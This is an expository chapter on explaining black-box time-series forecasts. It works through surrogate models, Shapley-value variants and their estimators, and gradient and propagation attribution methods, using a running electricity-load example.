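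Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, applied the approach to AutoGluon, software that automatically combines statistical models and neural networks into one forecaster. The models in such an ensemble need different methods of explanation, and permutation importance on the whole ensemble had been unstable. Zhao and Ma therefore trained LightGBM to imitate the ensemble's forecasts for 70 series of daily sales, one for each department in each of ten Walmart stores. The ensemble was trained on 1913 days of sales and forecast the next 28. The surrogate's forecasts look close to the originals in a plot, but Zhao and Ma give no overall figure for fidelity.

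To test the explanations, Zhao and Ma added an artificial price to the data with a known effect on sales. In their example, raising an item's price from $10 to $11 lowers demand by 10 units. They retrained the surrogate and found a correlation of 0.961 between the Shapley values for price and the effects they had added. But correlation ignores scale, so attributions half the true size would give the same correlation, and Zhao and Ma acknowledge that the test doesn't cover interactions. The result shows that LightGBM and Shapley values can recover a simple effect from data, but it is weaker evidence that they recover what AutoGluon does, because the paper describes retraining only the surrogate and not AutoGluon.

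Series of very different sizes cause another problem. Three of Zhao and Ma's example items sell about 1180, 117 and 12 units a week, an average of 436. If the explanations start from that average, the one for the smallest item has to account for a drop of about 424 units, only because the item sells slowly. Zhao and Ma avoid this by subtracting each series' mean from its forecasts and dividing by its standard deviation before they train the surrogate. The explanation then covers departures from that series' usual level, and multiplying by the standard deviation converts it back into units sold.

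They also found that fidelity depends on how predictable a series is. Their measure of predictability is high when a few regular cycles account for most of the variation and low when all frequencies contribute equally, as in pure noise. The surrogate imitated AutoGluon best on predictable series, where AutoGluon's own forecasts were also the most accurate. Both fell sharply for series that were almost as unpredictable as noise, and Zhao and Ma suggest flagging the explanations of such series as unreliable. Only four of the 70 department series fell into this group, but 2553 of the 3049 single-product series did, so a company that wants explanations for individual products would have to flag most of them.

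Even a good surrogate rarely matches a forecast exactly, so its attributions usually don't add up to the forecast the user sees. Zhao and Ma offer an optional correction that multiplies all the attributions by the same factor, but admit that it has no theoretical basis. In the load example, the linear surrogate starts from the grid average of 1075 MW and adds 50 MW for today's peak and 25 MW each for heat and the working day. The total is 1175 MW, 25 MW short of the black box's 1200 MW. Multiplying the attributions by 1.25 closes the gap but raises the attribution for today's peak to 62.5 MW, even though the black box adds exactly 50 MW for that input. The missing 25 MW came entirely from the interaction.

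### Explaining a correction to a classical model

Some forecasters keep a classical model and use a black box only to correct its errors. In *Physical explanations of AI time series forecasting using BAPC*, López and Sobieczky explain the correction as a change in the classical model's parameters. They fit the classical model, train a black box to predict its errors, subtract the predicted errors from the most recent data, and fit the classical model again to see how its parameters change. An engineer might learn, for example, that the correction is equivalent to a stronger effect of heat.

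Their simplest example is a series that is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second. The classical model is a constant, so the best fit is 0.5, and the black box learns corrections of −0.5 and +0.5. Subtracting the correction from the second half lowers its values from 1 to 0.5 and the best constant to 0.25. The explanation is the difference between the two constants, 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Its positive sign correctly indicates that the black box raises the recent forecasts.

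Like LIME's coefficients, this number depends on the neighbourhood, which here is a stretch of time. Subtracting the correction from only the last quarter of the record gives an explanation of 0.125. Subtracting it from the whole record makes every value 0.5 and the explanation zero, although the black box is the same. López and Sobieczky say their continuing research is mainly about how to choose this window.

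## Shapley values: dividing a forecast among its inputs

Because heat and the working day interact, the effects of changing one input at a time added up to either 300 or 100 MW, depending on the starting day, when the actual difference was 200 MW. The Shapley value handles this by changing the inputs one after another in every possible order and averaging each input's contributions. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee built SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on the Shapley value in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and released the method as a software package. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes the Shapley value as the de facto standard for explaining models.

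### All six orders

Three inputs can change from their baseline to their actual values in six orders. In the load example, the forecast starts at 1000 MW and ends at 1200 MW in every order. The table gives the rise in the forecast when each input changes.

| Order | L (MW) | T (MW) | W (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, T, W | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| L, W, T | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| T, L, W | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| T, W, L | 100 | 0 | 100 |
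| W, L, T | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| W, T, L | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The 100 MW interaction between heat and the working day goes entirely to whichever of the two comes later in the order. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each gets an average of 50 MW from it. The three Shapley values add up to 200 MW.

The general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

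Here M is the number of inputs, and S runs over every group of inputs that doesn't include i. The value function v(S) is the forecast when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one input and 1/3 when it has two. For heat, the four terms are

(1/3)·0 + (1/6)·0 + (1/6)·100 + (1/3)·100 = 50 MW

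as heat joins no other input, then L alone, W alone, and L and W together.

### What the axioms settle

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole difference.
- Symmetry: if two inputs add the same amount to every group that contains neither, they get equal shares.
- Null player: an input that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
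- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, an input's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

In the load example, the axioms determine the Shapley values without any averaging. Additivity lets the analyst treat 0.5·L and T²·W as separate models. Heat and the working day are null players in 0.5·L, so today's peak gets all 100 MW from that model. Today's peak is the null player in T²·W, where heat and the working day each add nothing alone but add 100 MW together. Symmetry requires their shares to be equal and efficiency requires them to sum to 100 MW, so each gets 50 MW.

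The equal split therefore comes from the symmetry axiom, not from the model. The model contains only a rule that adds 100 MW when both conditions hold. An engineer might reasonably attribute all 100 MW to heat, since working days are routine and 30 °C is not. No forecast could prove the engineer wrong, because a 100–0 split describes the same model as a 50–50 split. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out that dropping any one of symmetry, null player and additivity makes other divisions possible.

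Interaction indices avoid splitting the 100 MW by giving a number to the pair as well as to each input. For heat and the working day, the index is the forecast with both, minus the forecasts with each alone, plus the forecast with neither. That is 1100 − 1000 − 1000 + 1000 = 100 MW after a low peak, and the same after a high one. The explanation assigns 100 MW to today's peak, 100 MW to the combination, and nothing to heat or the working day alone. This explanation is closer to the formula, but the list of pairs soon becomes too long to read, and larger combinations may also matter.

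### From eight groups to 10³⁰

Each extra input doubles the number of groups in the formula. Three inputs form 8 groups, 20 form about a million, and 100 form more than 10³⁰. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, put the limit for exact computation at about ten inputs. Beyond that, the simplest approach is to average over a random sample of orders.

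Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP usually needs fewer model runs for the same accuracy. It relies on the fact that the Shapley values are also the coefficients of a weighted linear regression. They minimise

Σ_S k(S)·(v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ)², with k(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|)·|S|·(M − |S|)]

where the inner sum covers the inputs in S, and C(M, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full group, which forces the regression to match the baseline and the explained forecast exactly. With 15 inputs, a group of one has about 1700 times the weight of a group of seven. Kernel SHAP therefore samples groups in proportion to their weights and fits the regression to the sample.

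This is the same kind of surrogate that LIME fits, but its weights come from the axioms instead of a width chosen by the user. In the load example, the six groups between empty and full have equal weights, and the fit gives 100, 50 and 50. The surrogate still imitates the black box poorly, with errors of 50 MW for four of the six groups. For example, it gives 1050 MW for a hot day off after a low peak, when the actual forecast is 1000. Efficiency guarantees a match only for the baseline and the day being explained.

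TreeSHAP is much faster but works only for models made of trees. A leaf's contribution depends only on the questions along the path to it. In a tree of depth six, that is at most six inputs and 64 combinations, even if the model has hundreds of inputs. TreeSHAP accounts for these combinations without listing each one, and additivity lets it explain each tree separately and add the results. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, later adaptations extend this approach to interactions. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists similar exact methods for linear models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks.

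Recent estimators for other black boxes exploit a regularity in the formula. In the load example, the share of today's peak can be rearranged as

(1/3)·[v(LTW) − v(∅)] + (1/3)·[v(L) − v(TW)] + (1/6)·[v(LT) − v(W)] + (1/6)·[v(LW) − v(T)]

which is (200 + 0 + 50 + 50)/3 = 100 MW. Each bracket compares a group with its complement, the group of all the other inputs. Anything that contributes equally to both cancels out. Researchers had long sampled groups in such pairs because it reduced the error, and Fumagalli and colleagues proved why. Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits only the differences within pairs. It first trains boosted trees on the sampled groups to find the strongest interactions, then adds these to the regression.

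In a comparison of eleven estimators on eight tasks with 14 to 101 inputs, allowing about 100 evaluations of v per input, OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.50, and the next best had 2.62. On crime data with 101 inputs, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for an improved Kernel SHAP and 2.7 for averaging over random orders. Another estimator, which ignores interactions among five or more inputs, did better than OddSHAP on several tree models but much worse on neural networks, where such interactions matter. OddSHAP's computing time grows with the cube of the number of evaluations unless the user limits the number of interactions.

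Other estimators choose each new group based on the results so far. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model to the values already computed, then evaluates the groups that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. An earlier version could take hours or even days, an overhead the new one cuts by a factor of up to 1634. At equal total computing time, it was more accurate on average than the best fixed schemes when each evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. For much faster black boxes, it is probably better to spend the time on extra samples.

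All these errors are distances from the exact Shapley values for a given value function, so a more accurate estimator doesn't help if that function is wrong for the purpose.

### What it means for an input to be absent

So far, an absent input has taken its baseline value. SHAP usually compares a forecast with the average forecast over past records, so it averages over the possible values of absent inputs. The marginal version draws these values from the records without regard to the inputs that are present, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that match those inputs. The two versions agree if the inputs are independent.

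Suppose the black box is f = 500 + 0.5·L, which does not use temperature. In the records, half the days are hot and follow a day with a peak of 1200 MW, and the other half are cool and follow a day with a peak of 1000 MW. The average forecast is 1050 MW and the forecast for a hot day is 1100 MW, so the difference to explain is 50 MW.

| Inputs present | Marginal v (MW) | Conditional v (MW) |
|---|---|---|
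| None | 1050 | 1050 |
| L | 1100 | 1100 |
| T | 1050 | 1100 |
| L and T | 1100 | 1100 |

The versions differ only when temperature is present and today's peak is absent. The marginal version still averages over both peaks, and temperature doesn't affect the forecast, so L gets the full 50 MW and T gets nothing. In the conditional version, a hot day implies a high peak. Whichever input comes first therefore gets the full 50 MW, so each averages 25 MW, even though the model ignores T.

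This is consistent with the null-player axiom, which applies to the value function rather than the black box. When no other input is known, adding temperature raises the conditional v from 1050 to 1100 MW, so temperature isn't a null player under that value function.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but these are hard to compute, so they assumed independent inputs and used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal averaging is the right definition. They distinguish a quantity in the world from the number entered into the program. Heat and high peaks may occur together in the world, but an analyst can enter any temperature without changing the number entered for the peak. To find out how an input affects the output, the analyst should set that input and leave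 the distribution of the others unchanged, which amounts to marginal averaging. They warn that trying to improve SHAP with better conditional averages makes it worse.

Aas and colleagues, who made one such attempt, argued that v(S) should be the best prediction of the model's output for someone who knows only the inputs in S, which under squared error is the conditional average. Marginal averaging also mixes values that never occur together, such as a hot day after a low peak. In one of their experiments, with three correlated inputs and a linear model, ordinary Kernel SHAP did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. But they measured error against the conditional Shapley values, so the experiment shows which method estimates those values best but not whether an analyst should want them.

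Conditional averages also take a lot of computation, because every group of known inputs needs its own distribution of the unknown ones. Aas and colleagues either assume a normal distribution or give more weight to records whose known inputs resemble those of the explained case. The weighting worked well with up to about three known inputs, and the normal distribution was better with more. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional Shapley values as standard. In practice, the kind of value a user gets depends largely on the software. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) notes that the popular shap package mainly estimates marginal values, while the shapr package estimates conditional ones.

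The original version of TreeSHAP fills in absent inputs using the shares of training cases that reached each leaf. Kumar and colleagues class this as conditional but note that it can't credit an input that the trees never use. For the black box that ignores temperature, it would give temperature 0 and the other input 50, whereas the conditional calculation gives each 25. Aas and colleagues found that it can estimate conditional values very inaccurately when inputs are dependent. Later versions of the package also offer a marginal calculation for trees, so readers can't tell from the label "SHAP values" which calculation a chart uses.

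### The model or the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither version is right in general. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so marginal values are appropriate. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response uses a model only to learn about the data.

For the loan case, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, then replaced as many as ten of them, one after another, with the average applicant's values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost inevitable, because an input's marginal Shapley value in a logistic regression is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the change that the test produces. The result confirms that conditional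 values are a poor guide to changing this model's output, but it doesn't show that marginal values would work as well for a black box with interactions.

For the biological case, the researchers took real measurements of 1000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, which tends to pick only one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because it credited genes that the lasso had passed over. But marginal values did similarly well when the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours, so a scientist may do better to switch models than to compute conditional values.

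The three formulas from the section on effect curves illustrate the choice. They gave the same forecast for every day in records where hot days always followed high peaks. The forecast for the hot working day is 125 MW above the average of 1075 MW, and this difference has to be explained.

| Black box and version | L (MW) | T (MW) | W (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load formula, marginal | 50 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
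| Formula without temperature, marginal | 87.5 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Formula without today's peak, marginal | 0 | 87.5 | 37.5 |
| Any of the three, conditional | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 |

Marginal values distinguish the three black boxes, as an auditor would want. For the load formula, this depends on forecasts for hot days after low peaks, though no such days occurred. Conditional values use only forecasts for days like those in the records, so they can't be affected by how a model behaves on other kinds of days or show whether it uses temperature, today's peak or both.

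### Adding a causal graph

Causal Shapley values account for how the inputs affect each other in the world, which Janzing and colleagues deliberately leave out. To compute v(S), the analyst imagines intervening to fix the inputs in S and letting the others respond as they would in reality. This requires a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities influence which. Many papers confusingly call marginal values "interventional", but *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reserves "causal" for versions that model influences among the inputs.

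In the earlier example, the black box ignores temperature. T is tomorrow's temperature, which can't affect today's peak, L, but a spell of hot weather causes both. Fixing T would not change L, so the causal values are 50 MW for L and 0 for T. If T were today's temperature, raising it would raise L through air conditioning. Fixing T at its high value would then raise the forecast to 1100 MW, and the two inputs would get 25 MW each, even though the records could be identical in both cases.

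Asymmetric Shapley values use causal knowledge differently. They drop the symmetry axiom and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If T were today's temperature, it would always come first and be assigned the whole 50 MW, even though the black box does not use it.

| Version | L (MW) | T (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 50 | 0 |
| Conditional | 25 | 25 |
| Causal, if hot weather causes both | 50 | 0 |
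| Causal, if temperature raises the peak | 25 | 25 |
| Asymmetric, if temperature raises the peak | 0 | 50 |

Users with policy questions may need to see the credit due to an indirect cause. García-García and colleagues use the example of a tax cut that raises disposable income and thereby consumer spending. Ordinary SHAP might attribute most of the effect to income, while causal values also credit the tax cut. The causal graph is hard to obtain, because economists often disagree about what causes what, and in the load example changing one arrow moves half the credit from one input to the other.

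### Redundant inputs and impossible days

Kumar and colleagues argue that both main versions have serious faults. Conditional values depend on which inputs the analyst includes. Their example is a model with inputs A, B and C, where C always equals B. Dropping C from the explanation doesn't change any forecast, but it changes the shares of both A and B.

The correlated load records have the same structure, since temperature and today's peak can each be inferred from the other. With all three inputs, the conditional values are 41.7 MW each. Suppose the analyst explains the formula without temperature and also leaves temperature out of the explanation. Today's peak then gets 87.5 MW and the working day gets 37.5 MW. The working day loses 4.2 MW because the analyst removed an input that is unrelated to it and that the formula doesn't use. Adding the shares of today's peak and temperature together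 afterwards wouldn't prevent this, because with all three inputs they total 83.3 MW, which is still less than 87.5 MW. Kumar and colleagues note that if B were a protected characteristic and C a harmless-looking proxy for it, two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different figures.

Marginal values avoid this problem but, like ordinary permutation importance, depend on forecasts for combinations of inputs that never occur, and someone can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair. If a regulator banned the use of temperature in the load example, a company would only have to switch to the formula without it. This would reduce temperature's marginal value from 37.5 MW to zero without changing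 the forecast for any kind of day that has occurred.

Chen and colleagues reply that having two versions is not a flaw, since each answers a different question. This answers the charge that the method contradicts itself, but an auditor who needs marginal values still faces the risk of manipulation. The values also still depend on the list of inputs, unless redundant inputs are treated as a single player. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, go further than these objections and prove that SHAP explanations are, in a precise sense, uninformative about decision trees of unrestricted depth.

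### Relevant inputs with a score of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that Shapley values can give zero to a relevant input and a large score to an irrelevant one, even when the inputs are independent and the computation is exact. Their definition of relevance is based on logic. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any input were removed.

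A small model of this kind has two independent inputs: whether a large factory is on a fixed-load contract that day, and whether the day is hot. On contract days the forecast is 1100 MW in any weather. On other days it is 1200 MW if hot and 800 MW if cool. All four combinations are equally common, so the average forecast is 1050 MW. The forecast to explain is the 1100 MW for a hot contract day.

The contract alone guarantees that forecast, so it is relevant and heat is not. If the contract comes first, it adds 50 MW and heat adds nothing. If heat comes first, it adds 100 MW, raising the average to 1150 MW, and the contract then lowers it by 50 MW. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of 0 for the contract and 50 MW for heat. A reader would conclude that heat explains the forecast and the contract had no part in it, even though the temperature could not have changed the forecast that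 day.

Defenders can reply that the score is calculated correctly but misread. A Shapley value is an average of contributions, and here contributions of +50 and −50 cancel. The method isn't meant to identify sufficient inputs. But many users take a score of zero to mean that the input didn't matter, and SHAP charts include no warning against this reading. A fixed baseline doesn't remove the problem either. If the baseline is a cool day without a contract, the shares are 100 MW for the contract and 200 MW for heat.

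Marques-Silva and his co-authors have since proposed corrected scores that keep Shapley's formula but change the value function. In one form, v(S) is 1 if the inputs in S are sufficient for the output and 0 if they aren't. The contract then scores 1 and heat scores 0, as the logical definition requires. But the scores are no longer in megawatts and don't show whether an input raised or lowered the forecast. On the load grid, only L, T and W together guarantee 1200 MW for the hot working day, so each would score one third. An engineer would learn that all three inputs were needed, but not that today's peak adds 100 MW by itself.

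## Attribution by gradients and by propagation through a network

Estimating Shapley values takes many runs of the black box because the analyst sees only its inputs and outputs. With access to the inside of a neural network, the analyst can use backpropagation to get the slope of the output with respect to every input in one backward pass. The methods in this section turn those slopes, or other quantities passed back through the layers, into attributions. They don't work on boosted trees, which have no useful slopes.

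### Slopes as attributions

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of an image classifier's score for a class with respect to each pixel. They plotted the size of these derivatives, taking the largest value among the colour channels, to make pictures now called saliency maps. Close to any one picture, a network behaves roughly like a linear model, with these derivatives as its coefficients. To test whether the maps pointed to the right object, the researchers used the maps, with some colour matching, to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which, unlike their network, was trained on examples with the objects' locations marked.

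The analyst can turn a slope into a share of the forecast by multiplying it by the input's distance from the baseline. Suppose the working-day input W can take any value between 0 and 1. On the hot working day, the slopes are 0.5 for L and 20 for T, as before, and T² = 100 for W. The distances are 200 MW, 10 degrees and 1, so the attributions are 100, 200 and 100 MW. They add up to 400 MW, twice the gap of 200 MW. The slope for heat is steeper on the hot day than anywhere between the baseline and that day, but the method applies it to the whole distance.

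A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies the slope by the input's value, which amounts to using zero as the baseline. The result depends on where the input's scale puts zero. At 30 °C, with a slope of 20 MW per degree, heat gets 20 × 10 = 200 MW if the model measures temperature from 20 °C, but 20 × 30 = 600 MW if it uses ordinary degrees Celsius. In pictures where black is coded as zero, a black pixel always gets zero, so the map cannot highlight a black ball on a white background.

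Slopes can also be far too small. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the slope is zero, so x gets no credit even though it produced the whole output. A load model would saturate like this once every air conditioner was running at full power. Resetting one input at a time can fail in the same way. If either of two inputs is enough to saturate the output and both are on, switching off just one does not change the output.

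Saliency maps also look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the slope for a single pixel could change sharply between two pictures that look identical to a person. To smooth this out, they average the maps from many copies of the picture, each with random noise added. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They had no known right answer to compare the maps with, so they judged them by eye, which gives only weak evidence that a map reflects the network. Researchers have since tested such maps by randomising the network's weights. Adding noise can also take inputs outside their valid range. On the hot working day, half of the noisy copies would have a W above 1. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in the maps to these invalid inputs. Smoothing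 also would not correct the 400 MW total, since the average slope for heat would still be 20 MW per degree.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, averages each slope over the whole route from the baseline x′ to the case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the route covered. All the inputs move together in a straight line, so in the load example L = 1000 + 200·α, T = 10·α and W = α. The slopes along the route are

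- for L: 0.5 throughout
- for T: 2·T·W = 20·α²
- for W: T² = 100·α²

The average of α² between 0 and 1 is one third, so the average slopes are 0.5, 6.67 and 33.3. Multiplying them by the distances of 200, 10 and 1 gives the attributions.

| Method | L (MW) | T (MW) | W (MW) | Sum (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times distance | 100 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Integrated gradients | 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 200 |
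| Shapley values | 100 | 50 | 50 | 200 |

The attributions always add up to the difference between the two forecasts, a property called completeness. On each short stretch of the route, the forecast changes by the sum of each input's slope times its small step, and adding up these changes gives the full difference. Averaging the slopes along the route also deals with saturation. In the example with x = 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and x gets 0.5 × 2 = 1.

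A program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the right figure, and they advise checking the total each time. For the load formula, taking the slope at the end of each step gives a total of 207.6 MW with 20 steps and 200.5 MW with 300. The number of slope calculations doesn't grow with the number of inputs, whereas one ordering of the inputs in the Shapley calculation takes 10,000 model runs for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels.

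Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the same 100 MW interaction differently because they take different paths from the baseline to the case. Shapley values change heat and the working day one at a time and average over the two orders. Integrated gradients change both together along a straight path, and heat gets twice as much credit as the working day at every point because the formula squares it. If the model's input were the square of T, integrated gradients would give heat and the working day 50 MW each, although every forecast would be the same.

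The straight path also passes through days that can't exist. Its midpoint is half a working day at 25 °C, for which the formula forecasts 1062.5 MW. A network isn't trained on such days, so its slopes there may mean little.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the natural choice because it is the only single path that always gives equal shares to inputs that have interchangeable roles and equal values. Heat and the working day aren't interchangeable, since swapping T and W changes the formula. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They offer four new sets of axioms that single out the method, but a user still has to accept one of those sets. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between their method and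 Shapley's "somewhat subjective".

Integrated gradients can still expose faults. In a network that predicted whether molecules would be active against a target, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that atoms with different neighbours got identical attributions. The cause was a design flaw that kept the network from properly combining information about atoms and pairs of atoms. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, the name "charles" counted as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

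### Choosing the baseline

The attributions depend on the baseline as much as on the path. After a peak of 1000 MW, the load formula forecasts 1000 MW for three different days, any of which could serve as the baseline.

| Baseline day | L (MW) | T (MW) | W (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool day off | 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Cool working day | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Hot day off | 100 | 0 | 100 |

All three rows are complete explanations of the same 200 MW. An input whose value equals its baseline always gets zero, so the second row suits an engineer who assumes a working day and wants to know how much the heat added. The third suits someone comparing a hot Monday with the hot Sunday before it.

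For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has a score near zero, such as a black picture. A load forecast has no equivalent, because every day has a temperature. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest that users ask what they want to measure differences against. Another method, expected gradients, averages the attributions over many baselines. With the eight grid days as baselines, L gets 50 MW, T 41.7 and W 33.3, which add up to the 125 MW difference between the forecast and the grid average. The analyst no longer has to choose a single baseline day, but the choice of records still determines what the forecast is compared with.

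### Passing relevance back through the layers

Two other methods replace the slopes with shares that they pass from each layer to the one before. A small network shows how they work. Let l, t and w be the three inputs of the load example, rescaled so that 0 is the baseline value and 1 the actual value. The network has two hidden units and an output, which is the forecast's rise above 1000 MW:

h₁ = ReLU(l)

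h₂ = ReLU(t + w − 1)

rise = 100·h₁ + 100·h₂

The network gives the same forecasts as the load formula on all eight grid days. On the hot working day, both hidden units equal 1 and the rise is 200 MW.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treats the output as a stock of relevance and divides it among the units that produced it. If zᵢₖ is what unit i contributes to unit k (its output times the connecting weight), the basic rule is

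Rᵢ = Σₖ Rₖ · zᵢₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ

1. The output starts with a relevance of 200 MW.
2. The hidden units each contributed 100, so each receives 100 MW.
3. The whole of h₁'s relevance goes to l, its only input.
4. The inputs t and w each contributed 1 to h₂, so each receives half of its relevance, or 50 MW.

The total stays at 200 MW in every layer. But step 4 leaves out the constant −1 inside h₂. If the analyst counts it, the contributions are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. Heat and the working day then receive 100 MW each, and the constant receives −100 MW. The amounts assigned to the three inputs now add up to 300 MW, the same total as gradient times input on this network. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) includes a proof that this version of the rule always matches gradient times input, apart from a small number that programs add to the denominator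 to avoid dividing by zero.

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, passes back differences from a baseline:

1. Run the network on the baseline and on the case, and record every unit. The sum inside h₂ rises from −1 to 1, and its output rises from 0 to 1.
2. Divide the change in each unit's output by the change in the sum inside it. For h₂ this multiplier is 1/2, and for h₁ it is 1.
3. Multiply the multipliers and weights along each route from input to output. For heat, this gives 1 × 1/2 × 100 = 50.
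4. Multiply the result by the change in the input. Heat and the working day each changed by 1 and get 50 MW, and today's peak gets 100 MW.

The slope of h₂ on the hot working day is 1, but the multiplier is 1/2, because half of the rise inside the unit happened below the threshold and had no effect. DeepLIFT needs one backward pass after the two runs, and here it matches the Shapley values. Integrated gradients also give 50 MW each to heat and the working day for this network, compared with 66.7 MW and 33.3 MW for the formula. The two models agree on every day of the grid but can differ at values in between. For example, on a working day at 25 °C, heat adds 25 MW in the formula and 50 MW in the network.

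The division in step 2, called the Rescale rule, can still give no credit to an input that matters. Suppose a network forecasts the power sent over a line as the smaller of the spare supply (3 units) and the line's capacity (1 unit), and computes it as supply − ReLU(supply − capacity) = 3 − 2 = 1. With zero as the baseline, the multiplier of the ReLU is 1. Supply gets 3 − 3 = 0 and capacity gets 1, although no power would flow without supply. Integrated gradients give the same answer. A second rule, RevealCancel, adds the positive contribution to the ReLU's input (+3 from supply) and the negative one (−1 from capacity) in both orders and averages their effects on the ReLU's output, as in a Shapley calculation with two players. The positive contribution then accounts for 2.5 of that output and the negative one for −0.5, so supply and capacity each get 0.5.

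Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on simulated DNA. They trained a network on tasks that included recognising sequences with two particular motifs together. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes missed one of the two motifs, even when the missed motif closely matched its pattern. Using RevealCancel in the last hidden layer corrected this. The test is fair because the researchers knew which letters they had inserted, but it covers only one kind of interaction.

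Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT can explain two networks differently even if their outputs are equal for every input. Their example uses the networks ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which both output 1 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the inputs in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second, while integrated gradients assign 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Training could produce either version by chance. An analyst who wants to know how a network works might accept scores that depend partly on its wiring, but two input scores don't describe that wiring.

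In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and ask researchers to report the baseline, path or propagation rule with their results.

### Two uses in finance

García-García and colleagues describe a study by Nakagawa and others (2019), who trained a network to predict stock returns from factors such as risk, size and value (roughly, how cheap a share is relative to the company's accounts). The researchers used LRP to measure each factor's contribution over time, and the results differed substantially from the factors' rank correlations with returns. For instance, value could have a strong positive influence in a recovery but no influence, or a negative one, in a liquidity crisis. The network also predicted returns more accurately than linear models.

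García-García and colleagues read this as evidence that the network had learned effects that depend on market conditions. They may be right, but a contribution can also change just because the input's value changes. In the load formula, the coefficient of today's peak is always 0.5, yet its contribution relative to the baseline is +100 MW when the peak is 1200 MW and −50 MW when it is 900 MW. To show that an effect has changed, an analyst has to compare contributions at the same value of the input.

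The other study, by Cascarino and colleagues (2022), compared explanation methods on recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time. Integrated gradients were better at identifying when something important had happened, such as a jump in volatility three days earlier, while permutation was better at identifying which variable mattered. Benchmarks on artificial series with a known answer test such claims more strictly.

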